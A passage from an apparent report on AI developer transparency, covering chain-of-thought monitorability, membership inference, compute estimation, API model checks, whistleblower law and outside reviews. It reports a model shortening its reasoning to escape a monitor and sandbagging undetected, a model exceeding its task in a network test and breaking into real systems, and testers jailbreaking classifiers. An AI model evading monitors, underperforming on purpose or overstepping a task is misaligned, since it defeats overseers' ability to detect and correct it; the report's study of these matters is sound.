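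| Detection | The monitor catches harmful behaviour | Share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor | Partial |
| Uplift | Reading the reasoning helps the monitor | How much better the monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone | Full |

Faithfulness needs several tests because a model's written reasoning can mislead in different ways. A model may settle on an answer first and then justify it. To detect this, researchers add a cue that changes the model's answer and check whether the reasoning mentions the cue. Writing the text may also help a model reach an answer without describing how it does so. Researchers investigate this by altering the text and checking whether performance falls. Finally, a model could hide information in its choice of words, in which case rewording the text while keeping its apparent meaning should make the model perform worse.

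Uplift, the increase in a monitor's detection rate when it can read the model's reasoning, is simpler to measure. Suppose a monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful acts when it sees only the model's actions, and 85 when it can also read the reasoning, an uplift of 25 percentage points. If the uplift shrinks, either the reasoning has become less informative or monitors have become better at judging actions alone.

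Davies and Bearman chose the indicators from 21 candidates. They gave each candidate 1 to 5 points on each of five criteria: how informative it is, whether a method for measuring it exists, whether outsiders can verify it, how easily a developer can collect it and how likely a developer is to agree to report it. They then chose the best candidate for each condition, so some rejected candidates scored higher than some chosen ones. Naturalness tied with a measure of the reasoning's length and coverage at 18 points, and uplift tied with a measure of computing per token of reasoning at 16. They chose the more direct measure in both cases. They added architecture despite its lower score, because a model may still write out its reasoning while relying on it less.

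The scores depend heavily on the judgement of the lead author, who assigned them. A co-author reviewed them and about ten other researchers commented on the top candidates, but nobody scored the list independently. The scale defines only its lowest and highest values. Davies and Bearman describe the precise rankings as indicative.

They found that no developer reports all five indicators, but that at least one has reported each. They take this as evidence that reporting all five is feasible. That conclusion holds only if partial reports count, since uplift is the only indicator that any developer discloses in full. A partial mark usually means that a developer covered a single type of task, put the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or gave summaries instead of raw reasoning. Nobody has shown that full reporting on the other four is practical. Even on uplift, the three companies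 use different tasks and metrics, so readers can't compare their figures directly.

OpenAI's disclosure about Astra is an example of what this kind of reporting can reveal. OpenAI found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Astra can do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning, and it has more control over what it writes. In one test, OpenAI told the model only that a monitor was present, and it sometimes shortened its reasoning enough to escape detection. When OpenAI instructed it to underperform, it could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch this. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

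OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short statement from the day of the release, lists the finding among the seven most important things to know about the launch. The other two developers have disclosed similar concerns. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, though still legible, and Anthropic has raised concerns about its Mythos models.

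It is harder for outsiders to assess why Astra has more control over its reasoning. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture are not the cause. Press reports have suggested that Astra uses a "looped" design, which lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Qualified reviewers could test OpenAI's claim if they knew the design, but without that knowledge outsiders have to take it on trust.

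OpenAI released Astra despite the decline because its tests showed that the model respected safety restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Davies and Bearman had expected disclosure to protect monitoring, because a company would be embarrassed to let monitoring deteriorate. They acknowledge that Astra drew considerable criticism and that OpenAI released it anyway, so concern for reputation may not be enough to protect monitoring.

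The audit covers only three companies and relies on what they have published, which comes mostly from private tests that nobody else can repeat. It recommends that reviewers with access to the developers' systems repeat the audit.

### Use and harm after release

Companies in the Index average 25 per cent for usage data, the lowest result for any topic outside the upstream group. They average 29 per cent for impact, which includes the number of users and the largest government contracts. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI scored zero on both. Wan and colleagues call Anthropic a leader on usage data because it published findings from one million consumer conversations and an analysis of the work tasks people use Claude for. IBM and Writer scored higher, but partly because they explained that their business customers hold the information.

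Users of these products also lack some basic facts about their own data. Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI do not explain in their privacy policies whether a request to delete someone's data also removes it from the training data. Anthropic did not earn the point either, because it left unclear how a deletion request affects its current and future model training.

The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), published in April by the non-profit Partnership on AI, found more progress in disclosing usage than harm. It assessed 13 organisations, nine of which are also in the Index. The other four are the Allen Institute for AI, Cohere, Microsoft and Stability AI. According to Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports for it.

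They looked at four practices, which they divided into 19 processes. The practices were sharing usage information, supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. Partnership on AI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, the previous year's edition, gives examples of what these involve, such as usage by country, sector and purpose, total time spent chatting, and indicators of effects on jobs and the environment.

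Partnership on AI rated the leading organisations' progress as significant on usage information and moderate on incident reporting, research and feedback. It rated the remaining organisations' progress as limited on incident reporting and moderate on research and feedback. Their progress on usage information is limited in one version of the results and moderate in another. The ratings measure change between 2025 and 2026, so an organisation that published almost nothing in 2025 could make significant progress and still publish little.

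The public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Developers have warned about risks to entry-level workers, for example, but have not published research on the abuse of workers. Some voluntarily report security incidents but often overlook wider harms to users and society, and the feedback they collect is similarly biased towards security. Partnership on AI also points out that companies hosting their own services can study how people use a model without compromising privacy. This is harder when a model runs on other people's computers, so reporting on open models suffers.

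Child sexual abuse material is the main exception, because developers do report cases of it. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* states that the company sent 516 reports in 2025 to NCMEC, the American centre for missing and exploited children. Runway makes video-generation models and is in neither the Index nor this review. The count is useful, but to interpret it a reader would also need to know how much content people created and what share of the abuse Runway's filters catch. A higher number next year could mean more abuse or better detection.

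Published test results do not necessarily show how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI reports how often Astra gives unsafe answers about subjects such as self-harm, and how often it makes factual errors in conversations where users had flagged mistakes by earlier models. It chose difficult cases for these tests and warns several times that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, but the sections with these warnings do not give the ordinary rates. Wan and colleagues do credit OpenAI with disclosing significantly more than Anthropic about its products' effects on mental health, a subject for which the Index has no indicator.

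Outside projects count AI incidents from public reports, and their totals differ widely. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* cites the AI Incident Database, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. A separate OECD project counted 435 in one month at the start of 2026. The totals depend heavily on how each project finds and defines an incident. Neither count shows how many harms go unreported, or how many uses of AI cause no harm. Companies that host their own models have records that could be used to begin to estimate both.

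## Finding out from outside what a developer has not said

Some undisclosed facts leave traces that outsiders can measure. A model may be able to repeat a book it was trained on. The number of chips used in a training run and the length of the run set an upper limit on the amount of computing involved. Other facts come out through lawsuits, share offerings or employees. Most of these methods give a rough estimate or an isolated fact, and some of the best tests need access that closed developers seldom give.

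### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The tester calculates a score from the probability the model gave to each token in the text. The simplest score is the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is a token's probability. The loss is 0.69 if every token had a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if every token had a probability of 0.1. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) explains that a model is likely to have a lower loss on text it was trained on. The tester therefore chooses a threshold and classes any text with a loss below it as a "member" of the training data.

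Tests that use a model's loss to detect training data can wrongly flag text that any model could have predicted. A standard copyright notice, for example, will have a low loss even if the developer never collected that copy of it. Some methods therefore compare the loss with that of a second model, or with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

The true positive rate is the share of members that a test correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Suppose these are 5 per cent and 1 per cent, and one in ten of the texts under test was in the training data. Out of 1,000 texts, the test would flag 5 of the 100 members and 9 of the 900 non-members. The probability that a flagged text was in the training data is:

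(0.05 × 0.10) ÷ (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90) ≈ 36%

So a flagged text probably was not in the training data, and the test also missed 95 of the 100 texts that were. If half of the texts had been in the training data, the probability that a flagged text was among them would be 83 per cent. An outsider who does not know the developer's sources has to guess this share, and two people with different guesses can draw opposite conclusions from the same result.

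Researchers often summarise how well a method works with a single number, the AUC. It is the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen member as more like training data than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

### Early successes that proved little

To measure how well a method detects training data, researchers need some texts that they know were in the data and some that were not. When the developer has not published the data, researchers often rely on dates. WikiMIA, one of the best-known test sets, treats Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as part of the training data and pages from after the start of 2023 as outside it. The best published method identified 43.2 per cent of the first group while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the second.

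Membership inference attacks try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, got better results without using the model at all. On one test set, a program that only looked for dates caught 52.3 per cent of the texts from the training data, and a simple classifier based on which words appeared caught 94.7 per cent. Methods that didn't use the model also beat the best published result on seven other test sets. The table shows some of the comparisons.

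| Test set | False positive rate | Members caught by the best published method | Members caught without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages (WikiMIA) | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books from Project Gutenberg | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Image captions (LAION-MI) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Research papers, all earlier months against March 2023 | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Research papers, February against March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

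For the larger set of research papers, Das and colleagues only checked which years each paper cited. Even papers written one month apart differed in their wording. Those from March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than those from February to contain "GPT-4", the name of a model OpenAI released that month, or a formatting term from a conference with a deadline that month. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, likewise found strong differences between training-set members and non-members in all six of the after-the-fact test sets they examined.

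The test sets could not show whether the published methods detect training data, because a method could score well just by telling old text from new. The methods may still work, but a publisher who used one against a developer would face the same objection.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) avoided the problem by training their own models of up to a billion parameters. They also trained many reference models to learn how predictable each text was in general. The method, one of the strongest known, worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Few outsiders could afford to train even one reference model the size of a commercial flagship.

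The most careful comparison of methods, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 of them on OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data anyone can search. It matched members and non-members for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. It also excluded any non-member if 20 per cent or more of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. As a check, it ran a classifier on the words alone, which did no better than chance. The best AUC was 0.68, and the average for the 15 methods that need no labelled examples was 0.58. The compression comparison, one of the oldest and simplest methods, tied for first.

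Shi and colleagues then repeated the tests without matching the two groups. This changed the results by up to 0.42, raising some and lowering others. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised the AUC of the plain loss method by 0.29 and lowered that of the compression method by 0.31. A tester therefore can't correct for a poor comparison group by lowering every result.

Purpose-written mathematics problems were the exception, with the better methods averaging an AUC of 0.86 on them and 0.59 on everything else. For the largest model, these methods separated the problems in GSM8K, a popular set of school maths questions, almost perfectly. No company in the Transparency Index discloses train-test overlap, but an outsider might be able to detect it on a test of this kind. Doing so requires the model's token probabilities, which are available for downloadable models but often not through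 the interfaces of closed ones.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) gives two reasons why it is so hard to detect most texts in a model's training data. First, developers train on enormous datasets and may use each text only once, so a single text has little effect on the model. Second, texts overlap. If a hundred newspapers print the same agency report and a developer collects 99 of them, it isn't clear in what sense the hundredth was not in the training data.

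### Whole datasets and memorised books

A rights holder usually cares more about a whole archive than one article, and weak evidence about many texts can add up. If scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.58 means that members score about 0.29 standard deviations higher than non-members on average. With 100 texts in each group, the difference in averages would be about twice its standard error, which is suggestive. With 1,000 in each, it would be more than six times its standard error, which is far too large to be chance.

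But any other difference between the groups adds up in the same way. A newspaper could compare its published articles with unpublished drafts, but the drafts would be less polished, and with enough of them even a slight difference in style would look like proof. Some researchers try to do without a comparison group. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025), a survey, cites a 2024 method by Ren and colleagues that compares a dataset with altered versions of itself.

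Getting a model to reproduce a text is stronger evidence that it was trained on that text. In the standard test, a researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from a known document and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. An exact match is very unlikely to be a coincidence unless the passage is formulaic. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3 models had memorised some books about ten times as thoroughly as the researchers' worst-case estimate. The researchers could get a model to reconstruct a highly memorised book from a short opening passage.

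In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract the text of books from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They counted only long passages that matched the original almost word for word. They recovered 95.8 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok continued the book on request, while the other two did so only after the researchers had bypassed their safeguards.

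A business can learn more about copyrighted text in Grok 3 from this test than from xAI's disclosures. The test doesn't show where xAI got the text or whether the company had a licence. It is also weak evidence about other books. Ahmed and colleagues chose books that they already expected models to have memorised, and most of their attempts on the 11 copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less. They used different settings for each model, so the four percentages can't be used to rank the models.

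Failure to extract a book from a model is weak evidence that the book was absent from its training data. The model may have been trained on the book once and retained little of it, or a filter may have blocked the output. GPT-4.1 stopped complying with requests at the end of the first chapter, so the attempt doesn't show how much more it could have reproduced.

### Estimating training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research institute's database of AI models, explains two main ways to estimate training compute. The first is the rule that Writer used, which starts from the model and its data:

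compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

Outsiders can estimate how many operations it took to train a model by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by 6. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more are needed to work out how to adjust it. If the developer goes through the data more than once, the tokens count each time. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count. The method is accurate if the numbers of parameters and tokens are known, but most developers of closed models disclose neither.

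The second method starts from the hardware:

compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that it achieves in practice, is typically 30 to 50 per cent in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Meta did not get the Index's point for hardware, but its figure of 7.38 million GPU hours on H100 chips for training Llama 4 is enough for an estimate, since it combines the number of chips with the time. An H100 can do about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. At 30 per cent utilisation, the training took about 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, and at 50 per cent about 1.3 × 10²⁵. The number format is also a guess, and a less precise format would raise the peak speed.

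IBM reported both its compute (5.66 × 10²³ FLOPs) and its GPU hours (832,102), which allows a check on estimates of compute based on GPU hours. The two figures imply a utilisation of 19 per cent. An outsider who had only the GPU hours and assumed a utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent would have overestimated IBM's compute by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6.

The same arithmetic makes Writer's figures look unlikely. Performing 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs in 340,000 GPU hours would require every chip to run at 99 per cent of an H100's peak speed, unless Writer used a less precise number format.

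When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute from its test scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then uses the curve to work out how much compute a model with a given score would probably have needed. A developer with better data or training techniques needs less compute to get the same score, so the estimate can be too high. Epoch AI advises leaving such estimates out of any study of how compute affects scores, because the reasoning would be circular.

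Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent range for each estimate. The table shows Epoch AI's three ranges applied to the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs calculated above.

| Label | Range | Typical basis | Lowest to highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | Reported figures, or only utilisation assumed | 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | 10 times either way | A further unknown, such as number format | 6.3 × 10²³ to 6.3 × 10²⁵ |
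| Speculative | 31 times either way | Credible guesses at training time and hardware | 2.0 × 10²³ to 2.0 × 10²⁶ |

GPT-4 is in the speculative group because its estimate depends on second-hand reports of what OpenAI trained it on and for how long. The range is wide enough to matter under California's AI transparency law, which applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A speculative estimate of 6.3 × 10²⁴ would not be enough to determine whether a model had exceeded that threshold.

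Comparing the training compute of two models can be easier than measuring it for either one. Epoch AI argues in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI very likely used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although the exact amounts are uncertain. New post-training methods had made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training, and competition left OpenAI little time to apply them to a larger model. The argument relies on what a sensible company would have done under pressure, supported by a few publicly available numbers. It also depends on what counts as training compute. If a large model writes the training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the total should include the compute used to train the large model.

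Outsiders can also estimate a company's total computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI is the only leading developer to have directly disclosed how its computing capacity, measured in electrical power, has grown, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI converts the later figure into the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips. To do this, it had to judge what OpenAI was measuring, and it takes the gigawatts to mean the power of the computing equipment alone, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

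### Checking which model an interface serves

Most businesses reach a model through an API, which lets their software send it questions over the internet. They can see the model's name but can't inspect the model. A company that hosts someone else's model could save money by running a compressed version, and a reseller could substitute a different, cheaper model.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a statistical test of whether an interface is serving the model it is supposed to serve. A tester sends the same prompts many times to the interface and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how much the two sets of answers differ. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the tester can pool the answers, repeatedly split them at random into two new sets, and measure the difference each time. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits differ as much as the real sets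 do, the tester concludes that the interface is serving something different from the trusted copy.

Suppose a trusted copy of a model and the suspect interface each get the same prompt 100 times, and the copy answers "yes" 90 times while the interface answers "yes" 60 times. Two identical models would almost never differ that much by chance. In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied their test to 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

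*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. One provider sold answers as coming from GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, but both sets differed from the official models' answers on a mathematics test and a science test. A separate method, which identifies a model from characteristic patterns in its answers, gave broadly similar results.

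At the usual 5 per cent significance level, an honest service will fail about one test in 20, so an accusation needs more than one failure. A real difference may also have an innocent explanation, such as a different system prompt. A pass shows only that the test found no difference on the prompts used. The service might still substitute another model for longer questions or at busy times.

The test requires a trusted copy of the model to compare against. Anyone can download Llama and run it, but the only reference for GPT-5 is OpenAI's own interface. Outsiders can detect when a reseller's version differs from that interface, but they have nothing to check the interface against. At most, they can save its answers and test later whether OpenAI has changed the model under the same name.

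### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks models by showing users two anonymous answers and asking which is better. Developers quote its rankings, which seem independent of their own testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model there before release and withdraw scores they did not want. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

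Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats. If all 27 versions were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 10 rating points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points above their true level. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so part of the best one's lead would have been real, and new votes after release would reduce the error. But a reader who doesn't know how many versions a company tried can't judge how much to discount its score.

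Private testing also gives companies data about what the Arena's users ask and prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2 per cent. In an experiment, training on a small amount of extra Arena data improved a model's results by up to 112 per cent. That gain was measured on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions, so it doesn't show how far a model would rise on the leaderboard.

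The Arena's operators rejected the charge of unfairness. They pointed out that they had published information about pre-release testing since March 2024. They invited every developer to submit more models, and argued that a company that submitted fewer than its rivals was not being treated unfairly. They also saw no sense in publishing scores for models the public could not use. This is a reasonable defence of allowing private tests, but it doesn't answer the complaint about selection, because the operators could publish the number of versions a company had tested without naming or scoring any of them.

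### What lawsuits and share offerings bring out

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records that no outside test could reconstruct. The June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by authors, describes how Anthropic built its library of books. Staff downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites, mostly in 2021 and 2022. The company later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. The judge held that training on the books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

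Membership inference could at best have suggested that a given book was in the data. The court record shows where the copies came from, the fact that proved expensive. But that information came out three or four years after most of the downloads, and only because authors sued over books. A settlement also ends the search for documents, so the public may learn nothing more.

Evidence from outside tests can also matter in court. Ahmed and colleagues point out that in the two American cases decided by the time of their study, *Bartz* and a case against Meta, the judges noted that the authors who sued had brought no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books. A German court ruled that text memorised inside a model can be an infringing copy, though the ruling was under appeal.

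Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose facts that matter to investors. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their documents stated how much they spent on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these amounts with the estimated cost of training the models each company had released.

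| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Estimated share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (Q4 2024 to Q3 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (H2 2024 to H1 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The filings gave only the two Chinese companies' total spending, so Denain and Wu had to assume a utilisation, mostly between 15 and 35 per cent, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU hour. They ran the calculation 50,000 times with different values to see how much the result varied. It depends heavily on MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo 02, which they estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo models cuts MiniMax's share from 22.6 to about 12 per cent. OpenAI's total comes from an earlier estimate based on press reports. Still, the main finding would hold even if any of these figures were badly wrong, and it fits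 the research on open models, in which most of the computing also went into development.

In October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the document that American companies file before offering shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, while Tully (2026) attaches a "$441 billion asterisk" to the business in the headline of *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The figures are far enough apart that it is worth checking which contracts a total includes. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

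A developer's contract can also become public through another company's filing. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a June 2026 article on an investment site, SpaceX's filing disclosed a reported deal under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for xAI's computing power. Anthropic had earned no point in the 2025 Index for naming who provided its computers.

Companies write filings for investors, so the filings cover money far better than data or safety. Anthropic's spending in a quarter does not show how much compute went into any one Claude model, since that spending includes research and may include the cost of serving customers. Mowshowitz also complains that the S-1 plays down the dangers of AI and treats problems with controlling models as fairly ordinary business risks.

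### Employees who report a problem

An employee can reveal things that leave no trace outside the company, such as a test that managers decided not to run, but companies have sometimes made this risky. In 2024 press reports revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly called for a right to warn about dangers. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) describes the state's protections as a response to such concerns.

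Company policies only partly protect employees who speak out. Meta's written policy, for example, is better than its record. An employee deciding whether to speak therefore needs to know what legal protection they would have if the company ignored its policy.

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the research institute LawAI, explains that the law protects two groups differently. Any employee may report a violation of the law to the authorities, and SB 53 creates new violations by forbidding large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requiring them to follow their own safety frameworks. For the first time, employees who know that such a framework misdescribes what their company does are legally protected if they tell the state's Attorney General.

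A smaller group, "covered employees", may also report a serious danger even when nobody has broken the law. These staff are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The statute, published by FindLaw, bars developers from retaliating against them or using contracts to stop them from reporting.

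Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these employees, give anyone who makes a report monthly updates, and inform the board every quarter. But the law doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify who made a report, and that may not be hard in a small safety team.

LawAI identifies several other gaps:

- Contractors have no protection, although companies often hire them to test models for dangers. Outside evaluators have none either.
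- A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee would have to predict the scale of a disaster that has not happened. New York's law protects reports of significant danger to even one person.
- The danger must take one of a few forms, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping control. A cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out does not count, however large.
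- The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, while the law's other penalties go up to $1 million and a large developer has revenue of more than $500 million.

A whistleblower's own lawsuit might deter a company more than the fine would. LawAI expects a successful suit to bring damages as well as a court order. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for not providing for compensatory or punitive damages, and predicts further litigation over what a whistleblower can recover. Until a court decides, an employee can't be sure what a successful claim would be worth.

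Some of the limits on whom the law protects were deliberate. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people covered. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a group that backed the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would lead some to use the protection unfairly, and that supporters took seriously the companies' wish to protect their trade secrets. The risk to trade secrets is real, but it is a weak reason to exclude the contractors who test models, since the law protects reports to officials and not leaks to competitors.

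The law does not explicitly protect an employee who goes to the press, even in an emergency. It also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. The Attorney General must inform the legislature and the governor about these reports, but must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or the employee's confidentiality, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. So a whistleblower who follows the law may prompt an investigation without the public learning which company it concerns.

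## Letting reviewers inspect what is not published

When an outside reviewer reads a developer's private records but publishes only a conclusion, how much the public can trust that conclusion depends on what the reviewer saw and who controlled the published text.

### What each level of access can test

At the lowest level of access, the reviewer uses the model much as a customer would. This can show that a model can do something, but rarely that it can't. In June 2026 the evaluator METR tested Claude Mythos 5 through an API on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, so METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would require more time, more tests and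 more information from Anthropic.

The version of a model that customers use has filters that block dangerous requests, so a tester whose request is refused doesn't learn what the model could have done. Testing a claim about the model's underlying abilities or behaviour requires a version without the filters. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had such a version of Mythos 5 and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI published these results on 4 August 2026, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October.

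If the runs were independent, 9 out of 43 is consistent with a true rate of about 11 to 35 per cent. That range is wide, but it rules out the behaviour being a freak event in this test. The result doesn't measure how often the model would misbehave for customers, who use it with the filters on. The test also did some harm. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, which was its normal practice at the time but no longer is.

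Reviewers also need access to the filters to test them. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous content. The testers got past the classifiers using coded messages and "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects. The companies used the findings to strengthen the classifiers.

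The next level is the raw chain of thought. An outsider needs it to check a developer's claims that the reasoning is readable and that a monitor can catch harmful plans in it, because developers calculate all the scores behind these claims from the reasoning text, as Davies and Bearman point out. The outsider also needs details of the architecture to confirm that the model does its complex reasoning in that text. Developers hesitate to share raw reasoning because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information.

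Reviewers can use internal documents and staff interviews to check claims about what the company did, such as which tests it ran and how it counted the results. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". In an earlier review, which assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. However, the company usually decides which documents reviewers with this level of access see.

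A reviewer who works inside the company can test whether a safeguard works on the real system. Charnock and colleagues give the example of David Rein, a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A description of those systems would probably not have revealed the vulnerabilities.

Preparing for a reviewer can also uncover things the company didn't know. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into real systems during security tests, and had found three. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth case, from January. If a reviewer had asked Anthropic for its full list of incidents in July, the company would have unknowingly left that case out. *An alignment assessment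 of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that after finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### METR's review of the misalignment argument

The most informative example of a review based on a private document concerns Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). In it, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. The first of the argument's eight claims is that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Others are that Anthropic would very probably have noticed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder or more occasional misalignment. An appendix describes the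 safeguards on internal use, including automated checks of transcripts after the fact, restricted computing environments and human review of code.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. They based the review only on the internal version of the report, which included material that Anthropic had left out of the public one. They call the review "relatively lightweight". They could establish whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from its evidence, but not whether the evidence matched the company's logs.

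The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that such methods would detect a higher risk.

So METR agreed with the conclusion but not with much of the argument for it. This matters because limited ability is only a temporary reason to think a model is safe. If models become more capable and the evidence about safeguards and alignment stays as weak, the same reasoning will eventually lead to the opposite conclusion. METR had tested a newer model, Mythos 5.1, seven weeks before it published this review of the July models.

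The private material also lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could publish that judgement but not the examples, so the public can't tell how much weaker the reviewers thought it was. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since details of how monitoring works or fails could help someone evade it.

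### A longer review from inside the company

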